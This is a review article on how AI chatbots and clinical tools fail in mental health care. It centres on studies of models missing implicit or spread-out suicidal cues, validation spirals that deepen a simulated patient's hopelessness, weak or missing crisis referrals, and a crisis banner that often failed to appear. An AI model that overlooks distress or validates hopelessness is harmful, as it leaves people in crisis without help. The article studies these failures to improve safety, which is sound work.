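# Failure modes of AI in therapy: unsafe advice, missed suicidal disclosure and overstated risk

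## AI in mental health care and how suicide risk is normally assessed

Anyone who is thinking about suicide, or is worried about someone else, can get help now from the local emergency number or a national crisis line. People can call or text 988 in the United States and Canada, or call 111 in the UK. The international directory Find a Helpline lists crisis lines elsewhere.

Mental health care uses artificial intelligence (AI) in several ways, only some of which patients see. People talk to chatbots about depression, grief, anxiety and thoughts of suicide, and technology companies use software to detect signs of a crisis in those conversations. Some health services use statistical models to estimate a patient's suicide risk from medical records, and some therapists use programs that draft notes from the audio of a session. Any of these tools can harm a patient by failing. A chatbot may miss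 a hint of suicidal thoughts or give unsafe advice, a risk model may wrongly flag someone who is in no danger, and a drafted note may include something the patient never said. Judging these failures requires some idea of what a competent clinician would have done and how often clinicians themselves make mistakes.

### Where AI enters care

Most people who turn to AI for support use a general-purpose chatbot, an assistant such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini that its maker did not build as a mental health service. A therapy chatbot, such as Wysa, is one that a company built or markets for mental health support. Many lead the user through exercises from structured treatments such as cognitive behavioural therapy. The boundary between categories is not always clear, and sources classify Replika differently. *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI*, a survey study of US adults, counts it among the products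 marketed for mental health support, while Saltz and Leibowicz (2026), in *AI and Suicide Prevention*, class it as a companion app, a chatbot that plays a friend or partner.

Chatbots often run alongside a safety classifier, a separate model that flags messages suggesting a crisis. In their primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, Saltz and Leibowicz describe two arrangements as of early 2026. Anthropic runs a suicide and self-harm classifier that triggers a crisis banner in Claude. Meta offers outside developers a classifier with a category for suicide and self-harm, and the developers decide whether to switch it on.

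Clinicians use the other two tools, risk scores and AI scribes. A risk score is a number or category that a statistical model computes from information such as diagnoses, past self-harm and recent hospital stays. Clinicians see this score on a screen. An AI scribe records and transcribes the session, then drafts the clinical note, which the therapist is supposed to check before it enters the record.

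### What a language model does with a conversation

Today's chatbots, and the drafting part of AI scribes, run on large language models. Developers train such a model on a vast amount of text until it can estimate which word or word fragment is likely to come next. They then train it further on examples and ratings of good replies. When a user sends a message, the software gives the model the conversation so far, along with company instructions that the user does not see. The model picks the next word or fragment, adds it to the text, and repeats this until the reply is complete. *Generative AI in Youth Mental Health Apps* describes the result as a response that fits the context.

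The model therefore works only from the text it is given. Some products add notes from earlier chats to that text, but a typed conversation does not show facial expressions or long pauses before an answer, and it does not come with a medical history. According to Saltz and Leibowicz, past suicide attempts and self-harm are the most reliable indicators of future risk, but most AI systems have no access to this history. The basic procedure also does not include a risk assessment. If a user asks for help with a cover letter and mentions in passing that they have stopped sleeping, a cover letter is a fitting continuation. The model will ask about the sleep only if its training or instructions make that reply more likely.

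### How many people use it

In a late 2025 poll of 2,000 people in the UK aged 16 and over, 37% said they had used AI chatbots at least occasionally for help with their mental health or wellbeing. Mental Health UK commissioned the poll and reported it in *Over one in three using AI Chatbots for mental health support*. Use was highest among those aged 25 to 34, at 64%, and was 15% among those aged 55 and over. Two thirds of users had gone to a general-purpose chatbot and 29% to a dedicated mental health chatbot.

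American figures for young people are lower, though the question was also narrower. *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Bozick and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,058 people aged 12 to 21 in February and March 2025 and found that 13.1% had turned to generative AI for advice or help when they felt sad, angry or nervous. The share was 22.2% among those aged 18 to 21, but that group had only 147 respondents. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) asked 1,009 people of the same ages a slightly different question in November 2025, and 19.2% said yes.

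That looks like fast growth, but most of it seems to come from occasional users. The share of users who sought such advice at least monthly fell from 65.5% in the first survey to 42.8% in the second, but they made up about one in twelve of all respondents both times. In the second survey, use was higher, at 27.7%, among young people who had recently talked to a physician about their mental health, so many of them use a chatbot alongside professional care. Of all users in that survey, 63.3% had told nobody about their use.

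In the widest survey, Gallup questioned more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries and found that 68% had asked AI for advice and 33% had used it as a companion (Gault, 2026, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*). The advice could be about anything, so the 68% does not measure mental health use. Those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, but Gallup's researchers could not tell whether loneliness leads young people to AI or AI use makes them lonelier. Common Sense Media, a US nonprofit, has studied younger children. NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) reports that most children say they use chatbots for homework and when they feel stressed, lonely or anxious.

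Other estimates fall between these. *Generative AI as a de facto mental health provider*, a policy brief, reports about 24% for US adults in a preliminary survey and 28% for a community sample in Australia, but notes that robust epidemiological data do not yet exist. Much of the spread probably reflects wording, since "wellbeing" covers much more than "mental health advice", but the practice isn't rare even by the lowest estimate.

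A shortage of care partly explains this use. Among the UK users, 41% cited ease of access as a reason, 24% cited long waits for treatment, and 24% cited discomfort about discussing mental health with friends or family. Peart, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants*, note that only 47.7% of people in England with symptoms of a common mental health condition reported receiving medication or psychological therapy. So a fair number of users would realistically get no help if they didn't use a chatbot.

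### What a clinician does with a possible disclosure

Suicidal ideation means thoughts of ending one's life, from a passive wish not to wake up to an active plan. A suicidal disclosure is anything a person says or writes that reveals such thoughts, directly or through hints. Hints matter because people hold back even when talking to a clinician. Peart and colleagues cite a study of 35 consultations with UK family doctors in which only four patients raised everything they had meant to discuss.

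NHS England's *Staying safe from suicide*, the 2025 guidance for all mental health practitioners in England, recommends asking about suicide in words that leave room for a full answer, such as "What is on your mind at the moment about suicide?" Talking openly about suicide does not give someone the idea, and it often brings relief. The guidance discourages leading questions that invite a "no", and the common question "Can you keep yourself safe?", which shifts responsibility onto the patient. Practitioners should try to work out what a vague or metaphorical remark means. They should not take a denial at face value, since shame and fear keep many people from admitting to suicidal thoughts.

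If the answer is yes, the clinician then finds out whether the person intends to act, whether they have a plan, what they have done in the past, and what has kept them safe until now. Many clinicians structure this with the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale, a standard set of questions that lets different services describe severity in the same terms. The scale runs from a wish to be dead, through active thoughts, a plan and intent, to preparation and an attempt. People do not necessarily move through these stages in order, and Saltz and Leibowicz point out that a person can move toward crisis and back again within a single conversation.

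An expert group convened by the American Association of Suicidology, whose work Peart and colleagues summarise, divided the warning signs of suicide into two sets. The acute signs, which need immediate help, include threatening suicide, searching for a means, and talking or writing about death. The broader set, which should lead to contact with a mental health professional, includes hopelessness, withdrawal and changes in sleep or mood.

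The clinician and patient use this information to build what NHS England calls a safety formulation, a shared account of the present difficulty and of what makes the patient more or less likely to act on suicidal impulses. In the guidance's example, a man whose business has failed is in more danger when he drinks or feels he is a burden, and his brother, exercise and hopes for a new venture protect him.

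Where the danger is immediate, the clinician calls emergency services or a trusted person, breaking confidentiality if necessary, and may arrange admission to hospital. Otherwise the two of them write a safety plan. The usual model, by the psychologists Barbara Stanley and Gregory Brown, has six parts:

- the person's own warning signs
- ways of coping that have worked before
- people and activities that offer distraction
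- friends or family to ask for help
- professional and crisis contacts
- steps to make the surroundings safer

The clinician then follows up, reviewing the plan as circumstances change. If the patient needs more care, the clinician makes a "warm handoff", which means putting them directly in touch with the next service. Giving only a crisis number falls well short of this standard. Saltz and Leibowicz state that a referral to a hotline is not a safety plan.

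Whether a chatbot should have to meet this standard is debatable. Clinicians accept a legal duty of care, and they can phone a relative or see the patient again soon. A less demanding comparison is the "gatekeeper", a member of the public who has learned to ask about suicide, persuade the person to accept help and refer them to it. One participant in the consultation for the Partnership on AI primer suggested judging chatbots as gatekeepers. That seems a reasonable minimum, since all three steps are possible in text. The gatekeeper standard fits less well when a company sells its chatbot as therapy, or when a user relies on a chatbot as their only place to talk.

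### How often clinicians misjudge the danger

In 2015, 1,538 people in the UK died by suicide within 12 months of contact with mental health services. Clinicians had judged 88% of them to be at low or no immediate risk at their last contact, according to *Assessment of clinical risk in mental health service* (2018) by the National Confidential Inquiry (NCISH), a research programme that collects data on suicides across the UK. Many of these patients had well-known risk factors such as self-harm or substance misuse.

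The newer figure, from NCISH's *Annual report 2026* (2026), is only a little better, at 81% for deaths between 2013 and 2023, with no change over the period. Of the patients who died, 46% had been in contact with services in the week before. NHS England calls this the "low-risk paradox".

The 88% covers only people who died. It leaves out the far larger number whom clinicians also judged to be at low risk and who lived, so it is not the rate at which clinicians err. Some of the judgements may have been correct when the clinician made them, because suicidal impulses can change within minutes. Even so, the figure means that a "low risk" label cannot be treated as reassurance.

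In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which sets clinical standards, tells practitioners not to use risk scales, or the categories low, medium and high, to predict suicide or to decide who gets treatment. American practice relies more on instruments. The Joint Commission, which accredits healthcare organisations, requires mental health services to screen patients aged 12 and over for suicidal ideation with a validated tool. The two positions are closer than they sound, because this screening is meant to identify current suicidal thoughts, not to predict later behaviour. An AI risk score is a prediction, so using software to sort patients by such a score revives the practice that the English guidance is meant to end.

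### Two kinds of error

Any test for suicide risk, whether a clinician or a program carries it out, can fail to flag someone who is at risk (a missed case) or flag someone who is not (a false alarm). A missed case can lead to a death, and a false alarm can lead to an unwanted police visit or hospital stay. Fear of being sent to hospital is also one reason people hide suicidal thoughts.

| | Truly at risk | Not at risk |
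|---|---|---|
| **Test raises a flag** | Correct flag | False alarm |
| **Test raises no flag** | Missed case | Correctly left alone |
| **Measure for the column** | Sensitivity: the share flagged | Specificity: the share left unflagged |

Improving one of the two measures usually worsens the other. If developers set a classifier to react to weaker signs, it will miss fewer people but interrupt more conversations unnecessarily.

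Neither measure depends on the base rate, meaning how common real risk is among everyone examined. The base rate varies widely with what counts as "risk". In a 2023 government survey that McBain and colleagues cite, 20.4% of US high school students had considered attempting suicide. Deaths are far rarer, even among patients. According to NCISH, the suicide rate among users of mental health services in England was 35.5 per 100,000 in 2023. The rarer the outcome, the smaller the share of a tool's flags that are correct (the positive predictive value). A tool that tries to predict deaths will therefore raise a larger share of false alarms than an equally accurate tool that looks for suicidal thoughts.

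## Missed suicidal disclosures: indirect hints and long conversations

Chatbots generally respond more reliably to a plain statement of suicidal intent than to an implicit cue, a sign of risk that the listener has to infer from context. People often give these cues while asking for help with something else, and an hour may pass between one cue and the next.

### How a hint gets lost

Suppose a student spends an evening using a general-purpose chatbot for small tasks. She asks it to write a message telling her football team that she is dropping out, and adds that she isn't up to seeing people at the moment. Later she asks for a very short shopping list because she is hardly eating. She needs an email asking for an essay extension and mentions two weeks of bad sleep. After working on the essay with the chatbot for a long time, she asks whether her gym membership is worth renewing, since she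 can't really picture next year.

Any one of these remarks could come from a student who has a cold and a deadline to meet, but together they are more worrying because withdrawal, changes in sleep and hopelessness are all recognised warning signs. A friend who had heard all four would probably ask what was going on.

The chatbot may not ask about her remark that she "can't picture next year." Nothing she wrote mentions death, so software that looks for alarming words will find none, and the remark might only mean that she hasn't decided where to live. Her last message also contains an ordinary question, and the most fitting reply is a comparison of monthly and annual prices. The chatbot can give a friendly, accurate answer without addressing the remark.

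The problem is worse when the hints are far apart. By the time she mentions the gym, her remark about the football team may be forty messages back. The software normally still includes that remark in the model's input, but Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Context presentation and native conversation structure in large language model responses* that an earlier message can be available and still have little influence on the next reply. A safety classifier that scores one message at a time has even less information to work with, and none of the four messages would score high by itself.

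Earlier conversation can also change how a model interprets a new message. After an hour of cheerful replies about lists and essays, the model is continuing a text about chores. Liu and colleagues suggest that a chatbot's own earlier replies may lead it to keep treating the conversation as low-risk, though their experiment could not establish this.

A good reply could be as simple as answering the gym question, mentioning the sleep, the eating and the football team, and asking how she has been and whether she has had any thoughts of suicide, though she may well say no.

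### Early tests with hints

*Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers* (Moore, Grabb and colleagues, 2025) tested language models such as GPT-4o on short vignettes of common mental health symptoms. On average, the models replied inappropriately to at least 20% of them, compared with 7% for sixteen human therapists given the same task. One vignette paired a recent personal loss with a factual question, and a purely literal answer could have endangered a suicidal user.

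The 20% includes failures on vignettes about other conditions, such as encouraging a delusion, so it is not a miss rate for suicidal disclosures. It is also dated, since GPT-4o came out in 2024. But the vignette with the factual question illustrates the basic problem well, because the model answered the question and ignored why the user might be asking it.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Identify Implicit Suicidal Ideation?*, compared implicit cues with plain ones. For the implicit cues, they had GPT-4 write about 1,200 messages, each combining three elements: an association that psychologists use to measure suicidal thinking, such as a link between oneself and death; a distorted pattern of thought, such as treating one setback as proof of endless defeat; and an ordinary trouble, such as debt or academic failure. One message compares life to an overlong film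 that the speaker may not want to finish. For the plain cues, they used 309 posts from a Reddit forum where people seek help with suicidal thoughts.

A reply passed only if it clearly encouraged the user to seek support from professionals or other people and did not dismiss the user's feelings, deepen the distress, offer generic reassurance or promote reliance on AI. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, passed on 96.1% of the plain posts and 51.9% of the implicit messages. Llama 3.1 70B, an older model from Meta, fell from 65.7% to 11.6%. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro did best on the implicit messages, passing on 77.7% of them and 92.9% of the plain posts. GPT-3.5 scored about 31% on both, so indirect wording was evidently not the main reason it failed.

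The researchers then added a line to the instructions, telling the model that the other person seemed to be going through something difficult and that it should respond carefully. On implicit messages, Gemini's pass rate rose to 91.8% and Llama's to 34.3%. Li and colleagues conclude that the models mainly fail to recognise the cue and can write a suitable reply once something alerts them. That is plausible for Gemini but less convincing for Llama, which still failed on about two thirds of the messages after the warning.

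The two sets of messages also probably differ in more than directness, because a machine wrote the implicit ones and people in distress wrote the plain ones. GPT-4 graded the replies, and human raters checked only 40 of them. The size of the gap for any one model is therefore somewhat uncertain, though seven of the eight models did clearly worse on the implicit set.

Some hints depend on culture. *Evaluating the Safety of AI Responses in Suicide-Related Interactions* (Wei, Atwal and colleagues, 2026) used 15-turn simulated conversations in which the user mentioned plans that sound routine to an outsider but that people from a particular culture would connect with suicide. Peart and colleagues report that in this study GPT-4o mini referred to the risk in 5.6% of its replies, GPT-4o in 8.3% and GPT-5 in 41.7%. That is a large improvement in about a year, but GPT-5 still didn't mention the risk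 in more than half of its replies.

Models built for mental health have shown the same weakness. *TherapyProbe* (Chandra, Navneet and Zhang, 2026) tested three small open-source ones. On a conventional test of 50 direct crisis prompts, they offered appropriate crisis resources 85% to 92% of the time. Another language model then played patients whose distress and trust depended on the quality of the replies, while a search algorithm steered the conversations toward failure. All three chatbots missed suicidal thoughts that the simulated patient disclosed indirectly over several turns, and so did three general-purpose models in a repeat of the test. The search found 67 distinct failing conversations, 15 of which involved a missed crisis. These counts aren't failure rates, because the algorithm was designed to find failures. The results also may not apply to today's commercial models, which are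 far larger than the chatbots tested.

The most common failure in that study, found in 19 conversations, was a "validation spiral". The patient expresses hopelessness, and the chatbot replies that the feeling is understandable. The patient feels heard and discloses more, and the chatbot validates that too. After 12 to 15 turns, the patient is more hopeless than at the start, although each reply looks kind by itself.

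A warm reply is poor evidence that a chatbot has recognised danger. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (Judd, Vaz and colleagues, 2025) found that a fully open model nearly always expressed empathy and suggested some unspecified source of help, whichever risk factor the message contained, but acknowledged the suicide risk inconsistently.

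### The same cues, together or spread out

These tests don't show whether spreading cues across a conversation does harm by itself, because the messages differed in content as well as form. Peart and colleagues, at the Oxford Internet Institute, kept the content the same. With three community mental health support workers from London, they wrote nine scenarios covering depression, psychosis and domestic abuse at low, medium and high strength. Each scenario has five cues. In the depression scenarios, the user mentions avoiding people, poor concentration, little appetite, low motivation and bad sleep.

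All nine scenarios use the same scripted conversation, in which a young person asks for help with a text to a friend, a photo caption, a meal, a monthly budget and a weekend away. In the "concentrated" version, all five cues appear in the user's 21st message. In the "dispersed" version, they appear one at a time, in messages 1, 6, 11, 16 and 21. A control version has no cues. The researchers ran more than 7,400 of these conversations with six models in June and July 2026 and graded the reply to message 21.

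The five grades, from weakest to strongest, are no acknowledgement, empathy alone, gentle signposting (suggesting that the user might want support), firm signposting (telling the user to get it) and safeguarding first (dealing with the user's wellbeing before the task). Two of the support workers independently decided which grade each scenario called for. They agreed in 15 of 18 cases, and the researchers used the more lenient grade in the other three. The support workers wanted at least gentle signposting in every scenario, and something stronger in eight of the nine. Spreading the cues out changed only one judgement by one of them.

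It changed the models' replies a great deal:

| Model | Met the standard, cues together | Met the standard, cues spread out | At least gentle signposting, cues together | At least gentle signposting, cues spread out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 87% | 100% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68% | 59% | 100% | 91% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 3% | 100% | 71% |
| Grok 4.3 | 41% | 3% | 96% | 31% |
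| DeepSeek V4 | 39% | 6% | 100% | 68% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26% | 4% | 94% | 57% |

Despite its 3% result, GPT-5.5 offered at least a gentle suggestion of support in 71% of conversations, though this was usually weaker than the support workers wanted. By contrast, the share of Grok 4.3's replies that did not acknowledge the distress at all rose from 1% when the cues came together to 57% when they were spread out. For Llama 4 Maverick, that share rose from 5% to 22%.

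The researchers had lightly edited the concentrated message to read naturally, which could have made it sound more serious, so they repeated the experiment with the five cues pasted in word for word. The gap narrowed a little for GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3 but remained in all six models.

Grading only one reply raises a more serious doubt. A model that urged the user to see a doctor at message 16 and then dropped the matter would get no credit for it at message 21. Some models did react early. In one conversation, the model declined to help plan the trip after a strong cue in the first message. The scripted user also could not respond to any concern and moved on to the next chore, whereas a real person might have answered. Both features probably make the dispersed results look somewhat worse than the whole conversations were, though the support workers, who knew how the cues arrived, still expected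 a strong reply at the end.

The grader was a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, so it could have favoured other Claude models. One of the researchers graded 80 replies by hand, and those grades closely matched the model's (a weighted kappa of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement). Favouritism also would not easily explain why GPT-5.5's score fell by 56 points between two versions that the same grader scored.

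Two thirds of the study's scenarios concern psychosis or domestic abuse, and none of its cues explicitly states a suicide plan or any other crisis. The results are still relevant to missed suicidal disclosures because the depression cues overlap with recognised warning signs of suicide, and because someone who hints at suicide may well do so in the same offhand way. However, they do not show how often any model misses suicidal ideation.

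### The same messages in three formats

Liu and colleagues did study suicide risk, but in shorter conversations. They wrote eight sequences of five messages in which a user moves from vague distress to acute danger. Four become steadily more direct, and the other four rely on hints, farewell-like remarks or denials that don't match the rest of the story. Three experts set in advance the message by which a chatbot had to direct the user to suitable help. In July and August 2026, the researchers tested each sequence on the consumer versions of ChatGPT (GPT-5.6), Gemini (3.5 Flash) and Doubao, a chatbot from the Chinese company ByteDance.

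Each of the three chatbots received eight sequences of messages in three formats, making 24 attempts per format. In the first, the chatbot saw only the latest message, in a new chat. In the second, it saw all the messages so far in a single prompt, with an instruction to consider all of them. In the third, the messages arrived one by one in a normal dialogue. The chatbots intervened appropriately and in time in 10 of 24 attempts with single messages, 21 with the combined prompt, and 12 in the normal dialogue.

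The difference appears early. This table counts the attempts in which the chatbot had given an appropriate intervention by each point:

| Format | By message 3 | By message 4 | By message 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest message only | 1 of 24 | 9 of 24 | 15 of 24 |
| All messages combined | 11 of 24 | 21 of 24 | 21 of 24 |
| Normal dialogue | 1 of 24 | 10 of 24 | 13 of 24 |

The third message contained the first clinically meaningful sign of suicide risk, and the fifth described an emergency. A test based only on the last reply would count some chatbots as safe even though they had missed earlier chances to respond. In the dialogues, replies became less urgent in 12 of 96 steps from one message to the next, even though the user's risk was rising. These reversals occurred mostly in the sequences built on hints.

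The combined prompt put the evidence in one place and also included an instruction to use all of it. The experiment can't separate the effects of these two differences, so it doesn't prove that dialogue itself weakens a chatbot's response. The results also varied by chatbot. Doubao did worse in dialogue than with the combined prompt by seven sequences out of eight, and Gemini by three, while ChatGPT did better by one. With only eight sequences per chatbot, the results for Gemini and ChatGPT could easily be chance.

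The combined prompt may also have led to more false alarms. Four further sequences described severe distress without suicidal thoughts, and the chatbots wrongly identified suicide risk in 21.7% of replies to the combined prompt, 18.3% in dialogue and 11.7% with single messages. With 60 replies per format, these differences are too small to be conclusive, but they fit the usual trade-off between sensitivity and specificity.

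### Detection after hundreds of turns

Real conversations can run far beyond 5 or 21 messages. Kalinich, Luccarelli and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational trajectory degrades large language model detection of suicidal ideation*, inserted 400 statements into five psychotherapy transcripts and three synthetic ones, at depths from 0 to 200 speaker turns. Clinicians had confirmed which statements expressed suicidal ideation and which did not. Forty-nine language models and eight other clinicians then had to say whether suicidal ideation was present. The researchers had registered their plan in advance, which limits the room for choosing a flattering analysis afterwards.

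They scored the answers with F1, a number from 0 to 1 that combines sensitivity with positive predictive value (machine-learning papers usually call these recall and precision). With sensitivity $S$ and positive predictive value $P$, the formula is

$$F_1 = \frac{2PS}{P+S}$$

Low sensitivity or low positive predictive value lowers F1. If half the statements are suicidal and a reader flags every statement, sensitivity is 1 but positive predictive value is 0.5, and F1 is 0.67. F1 gives missed cases and false alarms equal weight, which few clinicians would. A reader who catches 95 of 100 suicidal statements with 25 false alarms and a reader who catches 80 with six false alarms both score 0.86.

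The clinicians' average score was 0.86 both at the start of a transcript and 200 turns in. The models' scores declined over the course of a transcript in every model family. Larger and newer models scored higher but still declined. At 200 turns, eight of the nine proprietary models (those that companies offer only as a service) still scored above the clinicians' average. For a patient, the final score matters more than the decline, but the decline means that a test with a short prompt will overstate how well the same model does late in a long conversation.

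Kalinich and colleagues extended the test to 1,500 turns for twelve of the best models and varied what came before the statement. The losses depended on the content of the earlier conversation as well as its length. Adversarial text, which is designed to make a model err, caused the largest drop. Ordinary therapy talk also lowered the scores, but restating the task instructions raised F1 by a median of 0.12, recovering 89% of what the models had lost. After adversarial text, the same reminder recovered only 38%.

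The reminder's success suggests that the models could still detect suicidal ideation in therapy transcripts. The original instructions probably had less influence after so much intervening text. This fits with the findings of Liu and colleagues, whose combined prompt also included a fresh instruction.

### Detecting a cue and responding unasked

Most of the proprietary models outscored clinicians at finding suicidal statements 200 turns into a transcript, while GPT-5.5 gave the expected reply in 3% of conversations after 21 messages. Much of the difference comes from the task. Kalinich and colleagues told their models what to look for and asked for a yes or no. In the Oxford experiment, the models were helping to plan a weekend trip and had no instructions to watch for anything. The Oxford cues were also weaker than a statement of suicidal ideation, and the researchers graded the strength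 of each reply, so a model could pick up the cue and still fall short.

Forgetting therefore probably does not explain most of the Oxford gap, since 21 short messages are very little text for a current model. Peart and colleagues offer two other explanations. One is that developers, like overstretched mental health services, have concentrated on acute crises. A company can write, test and defend in court a policy for explicit statements of suicidal intent, but the right reply to five scattered remarks is hard to specify in advance. This would also explain why GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3, DeepSeek V4 and Llama 4 Maverick often fell short even when all the cues were in one message.

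Their other explanation concerns how developers weigh a user's wellbeing against the user's request. Anthropic's published guidelines ask Claude to protect the user's interests and to volunteer information the user would want. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, lets the assistant assume that users value things such as kindness, but does not let it override what they have asked for. A model that follows OpenAI's rule closely would respond to a user's troubles when the message contains nothing else, but pass over the same troubles when they accompany a budgeting question. The researchers' data cannot confirm this explanation, so they propose testing it directly by running one model twice on the dispersed conversations, once with instructions to attend to the user's wellbeing without being asked and once with instructions to help only with the request.

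The results for ChatGPT are compatible with that idea. GPT-5.5 did very badly in the Oxford study when the cues were spread among chores. GPT-5.6 showed no such loss in the study by Liu and colleagues, where the simulated users talked only about their distress and ended in an emergency. The two studies also differ in model version and set-up, so the comparison is only suggestive. Peart and her colleagues tested the models through a developer interface, with no system prompt and with step-by-step reasoning switched off. The ChatGPT and Claude apps add company instructions and, in some cases, memory and a safety classifier. These additions could catch some of what the model misses on its own, but a classifier built to detect explicit crises would probably be of little help in a case like that of the student and her gym membership.

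Neither experiment measured how often a person would miss scattered cues in the middle of other work. The clinicians in the transcript study knew they were looking for suicidal ideation. The Oxford support workers set the standard by reading scenarios they had helped to design, and they never had to notice a remark about sleep while working out someone's rent. Some of them would surely have missed it too. In the experiments, scores on identical messages ranged from 3% to 87% among models that the public was using at the same time, so a user's chance of getting a suitable reply depends heavily on which chatbot they use.

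## Risk recognised but not acted on: refusals and absent crisis referrals

A chatbot can recognise a suicidal disclosure and still leave the person without help. We can look for where a reply went wrong by dividing a crisis response into four steps: noticing the risk, choosing a response, wording it, and connecting the person to help.

Suppose a man asks a chatbot to help him write to his bank about missed mortgage payments, and adds that his family would be better off without him. The chatbot first has to recognise that this may be a suicidal disclosure. It then has to choose whether to ask him about suicide, urge him to call someone straight away, carry on with the letter, or decline to continue. If it asks, a calm, direct question makes it easier for him to answer honestly than a stock paragraph about the chatbot's limitations does. Finally, it has to connect him to help he can use, such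 as a crisis line that operates in his country or a friend he has mentioned.

A chatbot can do well at one step and fail at the next, for example by asking a good question and then giving an outdated phone number. Different programs may also handle different steps. If a safety classifier controls the crisis banner, the banner can be missing when the chatbot replies thoughtfully, or appear above a reply that ignores the disclosure. A system can also flag a message and then take no action, as the plaintiffs in Raine v. OpenAI allege happened with a teenager's messages.

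If a man hints at suicide while asking for help with a letter to his bank, and the chatbot only writes the letter, it may have missed the hint or noticed it and not acted. In August 2026, the Axios article *Chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk* reported on more than 50,000 conversations simulated by Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour. The latest models were far less likely than earlier ones to encourage suicide explicitly, but most were still too willing to help with writing and other tasks when the user's distress should have been apparent. Transluce's chief scientist, Sarah Schwettmann, attributed this to poor detection. To study what models do after they recognise risk, a test has to exclude the conversations in which they missed it.

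### What happens after a model recognises a crisis

*DistressBench*, a study from the company Scale AI (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, October 2026), found that chatbots are good at spotting distress but frequently fail to refer users to resources. TIME reported this central finding the same month (Nix, *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*).

Licensed clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's side of 718 conversations, covering 23 kinds of situation from acute distress to the aftermath of a suicide attempt. Most conversations had three user messages and the rest had one. Each came with a checklist of 6 to 20 things a good reply should do, weighted by importance. A language model drafted most of the checklists, but the clinicians reworded 88.5% of the drafted items and added 1,731 of their own. Three other language models graded the final replies of 25 models,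 and the majority decided each item. In a sample that clinicians also graded, this panel agreed with individual clinicians slightly more closely than the clinicians agreed with one another (a kappa of 0.73 against 0.64).

The table gives the weighted share of items that the models satisfied. One model had the best score in five of the seven rows.

| What the reply should do | Median model | Best model |
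|---|---|---|
| Avoid moralising | 98.2% | 99.2% |
| Avoid harmful content | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| Show compassion | 85.2% | 96.9% |
| Recognise the crisis | 82.5% | 93.3% |
| Give resources the user can act on | 70.3% | 86.6% |
| De-escalate | 46.0% | 74.6% |
| Include a safety disclaimer | 8.3% | 84.6% |

The models did best where they only had to avoid saying something. The disclaimer row deserves little weight because the drafting instructions required a disclaimer item in every checklist, whether or not a clinician would have thought of one. Failure to de-escalate is a more serious weakness, since several models were compassionate in over 85% of cases but de-escalated in fewer than half.

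Rein and colleagues then took only the conversations in which a model had passed every recognition item, and counted how often it failed at least one item on resources. For a model $m$, this "recognition-action gap" is

$$G(m) = P(\text{at least one resource item failed} \mid \text{every recognition item passed})$$

Across the 25 models, 36,337 graded conversations met the condition, roughly two thirds of those eligible. The model failed a resource item in 12,824 of them (35.3%). The failure rate was 15.9% for the strongest model and 69.6% for the weakest, though the weakest model's rate is based on only 322 conversations because it recognised so few crises.

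This does not mean that a third of users in crisis get no referral. The researchers examined a random sample of 200 failed conversations and found that 94.5% offered some route to human help and 77% named a crisis line or emergency service. In 18%, the final reply offered no route. If those proportions hold throughout, the models offered no route to help after recognising a crisis in about 6% of final replies and about 2% of whole conversations. The usual failure, which still matters, was a generic or incomplete referral that lacked the specific service or safety step the clinician had called for.

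The models also did hardly better when the danger was greater, averaging 70.0% for users planning to harm themselves and 71.9% for users already acting.

A further experiment tested whether the models were unable to give the missing help or didn't favour it. The researchers showed 22 of the models one of their own failed replies and a reply that satisfied the missing item, both unlabelled, and asked which was the better message. They also showed the models the item and asked which reply satisfied it. For 85% of the lost marks, the model could identify the reply that satisfied the item but had not judged it the better message. For only about 4%, it could not tell the replies apart. In 39% of the explanations about resources, the model argued that leaving the item out was right.

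This suggests that much of the problem lies in choosing a response, though a preference between two finished replies doesn't show what happened when the model wrote the original one. Some of the preference also concerned style, since the models accepted the alternative in 10% of cases when it was the clinicians' reference reply and in 34% when another model had written it. The models may sometimes have been right, because a reply that asks one good question could serve a person better than one that satisfies nine checklist items.

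Reply length also complicates the scores, because a longer reply has more chances to satisfy an item. Muse Spark 1.2 ranked first overall with a median reply of 747 words, compared with 320 across all the models. Adjusting for length moved it to seventh. The adjustment may penalise long replies too much, because a safety plan takes space, but many people in crisis would not read 747 words.

### The missing banner in ChatGPT Health

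A banner with a crisis number avoids some of these difficulties because its content is short and fixed, so it only has to appear at the right time. OpenAI says that when people express suicidal intent, ChatGPT refers them to the 988 line in the United States, Samaritans in the UK and Find a Helpline elsewhere. ChatGPT Health, a feature for health questions that OpenAI launched on 7 January 2026, has a "Help is available" banner that links to 988.

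Doctors at Mount Sinai in New York tested ChatGPT Health two days after its launch (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*). For the main part of the study, they wrote 60 medical case descriptions and submitted each in 16 versions, which varied the patient's race and sex, whether a friend or relative made a misleading remark, and whether the patient faced an obstacle to getting care. ChatGPT Health had to explain the case in at most 150 words and choose one of four levels of urgency, from staying at home to going to the emergency department.

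For the banner, the researchers used seven scenarios involving suicidal thoughts. Each had one form with only symptoms and history, and another that added findings such as blood tests and vital signs. With 16 versions of each form, this produced 224 replies, and the banner appeared with 41 of them. The study's supplement gives the counts for each scenario, which add up as follows:

| Suicidal thoughts in the scenario | Banner, test results included | Banner, no test results | Banner, both forms |
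|---|---|---|---|
| Active, with a method in mind (3 scenarios) | 0 of 48 | 16 of 48 | 16 of 96 (17%) |
| Active, no method in mind (3 scenarios) | 16 of 48 | 7 of 48 | 23 of 96 (24%) |
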